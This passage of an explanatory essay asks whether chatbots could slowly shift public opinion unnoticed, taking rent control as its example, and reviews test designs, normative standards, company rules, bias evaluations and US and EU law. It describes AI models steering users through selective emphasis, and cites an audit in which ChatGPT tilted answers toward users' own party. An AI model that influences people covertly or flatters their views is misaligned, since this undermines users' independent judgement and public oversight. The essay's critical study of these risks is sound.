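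Suppose that models lean against rent caps but have no lean on tariffs. Over two years, support for caps falls by 5 points among heavy users and 3 points among light users, while support for tariffs falls by 2 points in both groups. News about rents could explain the 3-point fall in support for caps that both groups share. If heavy users were also drifting toward markets in general, their support for tariffs should have fallen more than light users' did, but it fell by the same amount. The models may therefore have caused the additional 2-point fall in support for caps among heavy users.

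Researchers have looked for a similar pattern in language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tested whether words that ChatGPT favours became more common in speech after its release, compared with words that had followed similar trends before it. The method works only if ChatGPT hasn't affected the comparison words, so the researchers excluded close synonyms. A study of opinions would face the same difficulty. A tenant who has adopted a market-oriented explanation of rents may apply it to wages, and views on wages could then no longer serve as an unaffected comparison.

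Newspapers could also explain most of this pattern. Models learn from newspapers and economists, and heavy users may read the same newspapers, so their opinions could match the models' lean even if chatbots had no influence on them. A model update could help test this explanation. If an update reversed a model's lean on rent caps, and its heaviest users' opinions also reversed over the following months while newspapers kept printing the same arguments, newspapers would be a poor explanation for the change.

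The full claim also requires that people don't notice the shift. To test this, researchers would have to ask users which side they think their chatbot favours, and compare how users remember their old opinions with the answers they gave at the time. The claim also requires that the new view becomes the accepted one, so researchers would have to ask people, including non-users, what they think most others believe about rent caps.

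### What would count against the claim

A trial with 39,200 people per group, comparing an ordinary model with a version whose lean had been removed, would have a margin of error of about 0.014 SD. If it found no difference after a year, it would rule out a shift of even 0.02 SD among participants. The claim would also lose support if heavy users' opinions moved no further on subjects where models lean than on others, or if a model's lean reversed and its users' opinions continued their earlier trend for a year.

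The monitoring record alone could be enough to rule out a gradual shift in consensus. If it showed that companies' models leaned in different directions on rents, or that the lean flipped every few months, chatbots might still influence many individuals, but they wouldn't be moving a whole society one way. If surveys showed that most users could name the side their chatbot favoured, any shift would not be going unnoticed.

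Small trials that find no effect are weak evidence against the claim. But people who believe the claim need to state in advance how large a shift they expect and by when. Otherwise, they can dismiss every negative result by saying that the effect is too slow or too small for the trial to detect. A reasonable threshold might be 0.1 standard deviations within five years. A smaller shift seems unlikely to change what a society takes for granted, unless it is concentrated among the people who make or report on policy.

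## When would such influence be wrong, and what do developers and laws require?

Most academic economists reject the idea that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. In a hypothetical case, chatbots' everyday answers persuade most tenants of the economists' view over five years, without a campaign and without the tenants noticing. If the economists are right, those tenants now understand the housing market better, but it is harder to say whether anyone has wronged them.

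Whether such influence is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. Possible standards include whether it moves people toward what experts believe, whether it changes their views the way deliberation would, whether the model's answers treat both sides evenly, and whether other people can see the influence and challenge it.

### Agreement with experts

A tenant can't tell from her own street how many flats a rent cap stops from being built. Economists can compare places with and without caps, so it makes sense for her to rely on them, much as she relies on a doctor. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats this kind of reliance as healthy only if the source is reliable and people's trust depends on how reliable it is. A tenant who would believe a chatbot just as readily if it were wrong doesn't meet the second condition, even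 when its answer is right.

The trouble with this standard is that economists know more than other people about what a cap does, but not about whether a city should want one. The economists in Sapienza and Zingales's survey agreed far more about what the 2009 stimulus had done than about whether it was worth the cost. Expert opinion also changes, so a model that had persuaded the public to accept American economists' views in the 1980s would have taught people some things that economists later abandoned.

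By this standard, chatbots do nothing wrong if they convince tenants that rent caps reduce building. A drop in support for caps is acceptable only if it follows from that belief and the chatbots have not also passed on economists' priorities.

### Agreement with citizens who deliberate

Hewitt and his colleagues propose using deliberative polls as the standard. The main argument for this is that people who disagree about rent caps might still agree on a fair way to make up their minds. *DeliberationBench* discusses three common worries about chatbots: that they could give one political side an undemocratic advantage, pull people away from the truth, or bypass their reasoning. Deliberation should reduce all three, because participants meet people who disagree with them, learn relevant facts and change their minds for reasons they recognise.

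Hewitt and his colleagues raise several objections to their own method. Whoever writes the briefing papers chooses what to emphasise, for example by putting the housing shortage on the first page, just as a chatbot's developer might. Poll results go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might also inform people better than the poll did, in which case the difference shouldn't count against it. The researchers suggest investigating large differences one by one, especially those that would benefit the model's owner, and advise against training models to match the polls.

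Their comparison also doesn't limit how far opinion may shift. Suppose support for caps fell by 3 points among citizens who deliberated for a weekend and by 15 points among people who used chatbots for years. The direction would match, but the chatbots would have moved opinion five times as far.

This standard cannot yet be applied to rent control, because none of the proposals in the study concerns it. Citizens who heard from economists, landlords and tenants might turn against rent caps, or they might decide that security for current tenants is worth having somewhat less housing built.

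### Even treatment of both sides

The companies that make chatbots are unelected, so they have no obvious right to favour one side of a question that divides voters. Treating both sides evenly also lets landlords and tenants use the same chatbot without suspecting that it favours the other side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it makes a more persuasive case for one side, even subtly.

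But the evidence isn't always evenly divided. A chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that rent caps increase building and the claim that they reduce it would leave the tenant with a false picture of the research. Metaxa and Engler point to research in which optimising models for truthfulness made them lean left, so correcting the lean could make the models less accurate. On rent control, by contrast, an accurate account of what economists think about building would sound market-oriented.

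It is also unclear which sides deserve equal space. Someone who opposes a rent cap may want public housebuilding, higher housing benefits or a tax on land. A chatbot that balances the cases for and against caps could still leave out all of these.

### Separating facts from values

Part of the conflict between accuracy and balance comes from treating rent control as one question. A cap might let 5,000 households stay in homes they would otherwise have had to leave, but lead to 2,000 fewer flats over ten years. Economists can try to estimate both numbers. Whether the city should adopt the cap depends on how much the security of current tenants matters compared with the needs of people still looking for a flat, and economists can't settle that with an estimate.

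A chatbot could therefore follow experts on the estimates while treating people's priorities evenhandedly. Anthropic's rules allow this, since Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If economists largely agree that caps reduce building, Claude can say so plainly, but should still present different views on whether the loss is worth it.

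In practice, it is harder to separate reporting facts from suggesting a verdict. A chatbot can report both numbers correctly and still suggest a verdict by opening with the 2,000 missing flats and mentioning the 5,000 households at the end. To be fair, it must also be even-handed in which facts it selects and how it orders them, but it doesn't have to present well-supported facts as doubtful.

### Openness to challenge

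One can also judge influence by whether other people can find out what chatbots are telling tenants, dispute it and get mistakes corrected. This standard is useful because people can apply it without first agreeing on who is right about rent control. Anthropic applies a version of it to single conversations. It considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude influences someone in a way that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that Claude would expect the person to be upset to discover.

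However, openness does not make a false answer true, and it may protect people less than it seems to. The Chinese textbooks and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings showed that a source can change people's opinions even when they know which side it favours.

The five-year shift on rent control fails this standard even if every answer was accurate. Tenants' unions never had a text to reply to, and if the economists were wrong about one city's cap, the error could go unnoticed for years. This is probably the most important standard for a gradual shift, because people can correct the shift only if they can see it. Each answer can pass a check for accuracy or balance while millions of similar answers together move opinion.

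### Is this different from teaching economics?

An economics lecturer also moves students toward the economists' view of rent control, and few people object. One possible difference from chatbots is that teachers are many, visible and open to dispute. But modern chatbots cite sources and let users argue back, so whether this difference holds needs testing.

The point about numbers holds up best. A student who changes university gets a different lecturer with different examples, but Gürdal and Torul's tests suggest that a tenant who changes chatbots will probably get much the same answer. Anthropic warns in its constitution that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it names the "homogenization of views" as something to avoid. It also describes Claude's replies as more like policies than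 individual choices, because many people send similar messages. If a thousand tenants ask why rents are high, deciding what to mention first is more like setting a curriculum than giving an opinion, because the choice affects what all of them learn.

Visibility is more mixed. A rival economist can read a lecturer's reading list, but chatbot answers are private. Links make some answers easier to check than a lecture, but the tenant can check only what the answer includes. If an answer cites five accurate studies on the housing shortage and none on landlords' pricing power, she will find nothing wrong when she checks the links. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is going to be less constrained on sensitive topics* similarly argues, about OpenAI's rules, that including or excluding information is an editorial decision even when an algorithm makes it.

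A chatbot may be easier to dispute than a lecturer, since the tenant can object whenever she likes and ask for the best case for rent caps. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. But the tenant will ask for the other side's case only if she suspects something is missing, and other tenants won't hear her objection, whereas a class would hear a student's.

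The student also chose to study economics and can expect its assumptions, while the tenant only wanted to know about her rent.

Real teaching isn't always as open as it is in this comparison, as the choice of topics for liberal lecturers on the American judges' course suggests. By the standard of a good lecturer, it would be hard to fault a chatbot that cited its sources, volunteered the main opposing argument and gave answers that anyone could look up. The biggest gap now is that outsiders have no full record of what chatbots typically tell people.

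### What the companies promise

Under Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms and avoid volunteering political opinions. The constitution's honesty rules apply more directly to accurate but slanted answers, because they include selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to deceive someone.

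However, Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create a false belief, which doesn't cover a model that always mentions rent caps last out of a habit learned from its training text. Businesses that build products on Claude can also turn off its balanced presentation of views, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, says models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. By March 2026, objectivity was a default that users and developers could override only with explicit instructions, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

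On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the rule on objectivity remains. Users can ask for a particular slant, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from guesses about what they would like to hear. The promise about system messages apparently remains too, since the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the document's "red-line principles" did not change.

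OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the new version. One example may be the Princeton audit's finding that ChatGPT tilted its answers toward the user's own party when the user hadn't asked for that. Fixing this tilt would also remove a counterweight to any lean shared by all users' answers.

According to Metaxa and Engler, Meta's Llama team said it wanted to remove bias and have its models articulate both sides of contentious issues, and the company's newer Superintelligence team has stated similar goals. They also report that Google at first restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and that Gemini has more recently tended to present both sides of political questions.

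### How they measure it

Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness by giving them pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and comparing the replies. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 66.

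The comparison wasn't entirely equal. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the replies, although GPT-5 graded a sample and agreed with Claude's even-handedness ratings 92 percent of the time.

A model could pass this test and still lean in ordinary use. It might write equally good essays for and against rent caps, but start with the housing shortage whenever someone asks why rents are high. The test would not detect this, because that question has no opposite to pair it with. Each user also sees only one reply of a pair, and that reply may not mention opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them more often than the other models tested, but in only 46 percent of its replies. Many of the prompts asked for one-sided writing, so the share may be higher for plain questions.

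OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the tenant's situation because its roughly 500 prompts include neutral questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five prompts ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five kinds of bias, including "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect.

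OpenAI applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If about 3 percent are political, as in the collections that Zu studied, up to one in 300 political responses could show signs of bias. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume, that would be up to 1.8 million responses a week.

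A single headline figure reveals little, because the result also depends on which questions are asked and what counts as bias. In The Washington Post's test the following June, most of a newer OpenAI model's answers to contentious questions gave only left-leaning arguments. The two results don't contradict each other, because the newspaper's questions were more divisive than most and it counted arguments instead of grading bias.

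OpenAI's test is likely to miss a slow shift for two reasons. It scores each answer's bias from 0 to 1 regardless of direction, so an average score doesn't show whether small biases cancel out or all point the same way. It also leaves out web search, which can introduce its own bias.

### The American order on "woke AI"

Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and are ideologically neutral.

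In December 2025, the White House budget office followed up by telling agencies to write the principles into contracts. Agencies must also ask sellers for documents about how a model works and a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

The order promotes accuracy and even treatment, but it probably wouldn't apply to the shift in this example. Its neutrality principle forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, so it doesn't cover an unintended lean. The truthfulness principle could apply to a false statement about rents, but not to an accurate answer with a slanted emphasis. The order also covers only what the government buys, though it could affect the public if companies also adjust the models they sell more widely.

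A government that judges neutrality can introduce its own lean. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and a later administration could name free-market economics. If every company adjusted its models to satisfy the same buyer, the models' answers would become more alike, and a shared lean would be more likely.

### European law

The European Union has broader laws, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a lean like the ones they measured remains legal under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, although they describe it as not yet in force. It applies in stages, with duties for general-purpose models starting a year later.

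Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this includes testing for a political lean. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The researchers doubt that a slanted edit would count as a systemic risk, because the law's examples involve illegal, false or discriminatory content. The law's preamble does mention harmful bias and threats to democratic values, so a regulator could interpret the term more broadly.

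The act puts stricter rules on systems intended to influence elections or voting. A chatbot that explains rents has no such purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that these rules might apply if researchers proved that the models influence votes, but proof of an effect wouldn't by itself show an intention. The act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for an accurate answer about rent caps.

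The act's labelling rules wouldn't help much either. A publisher must disclose that a model wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper could therefore run an edited article on rents that repeats a chatbot's explanation without mentioning the chatbot. Even if the article were labelled, readers would learn that a model wrote it, but not that it favoured one side.

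The Digital Services Act comes closer. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must investigate and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Google's search engine is large enough to fall under these rules, so the rules could cover the AI summary that the tenant reads above her search results.

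Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat an unintended lean as a systemic risk without proof that it harms public debate. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the law effectively, since large technology companies oppose it and platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support independent data access for researchers. Regulators may therefore need evidence of harm before they can act, but researchers may be unable to gather that evidence until regulators force companies to release data.

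| Rule | Standard it mainly serves | Would it catch a slow, unintended shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution and paired requests | Even treatment | Not reliably, because plain questions have no opposite |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and bias test | Even treatment | Only if one-sided coverage is obvious in single answers |
| Meta's and Google's approaches | Even treatment | Unclear, since a general aim is not a test |
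| US order | Even treatment and accuracy | Unlikely, because the neutrality rule covers intentional slants |
| EU AI Act | Openness to challenge, through documentation and labels | Unlikely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Openness to challenge, through audits and data access | Possibly, if regulators count a lean as a risk to civic discourse |

None of these rules uses citizens' deliberation as a standard, and most target bad answers or bad intentions, which a slow shift may not involve. A rule aimed at slow shifts could require companies to ask their chatbots a fixed list of plain questions about rents, wages, trade and debt every month and publish the answers. Regulators wouldn't have to decide who is right about rent caps. If the housing shortage moved to the top of every answer in March, a tenants' union could see the change and publish a reply in April.
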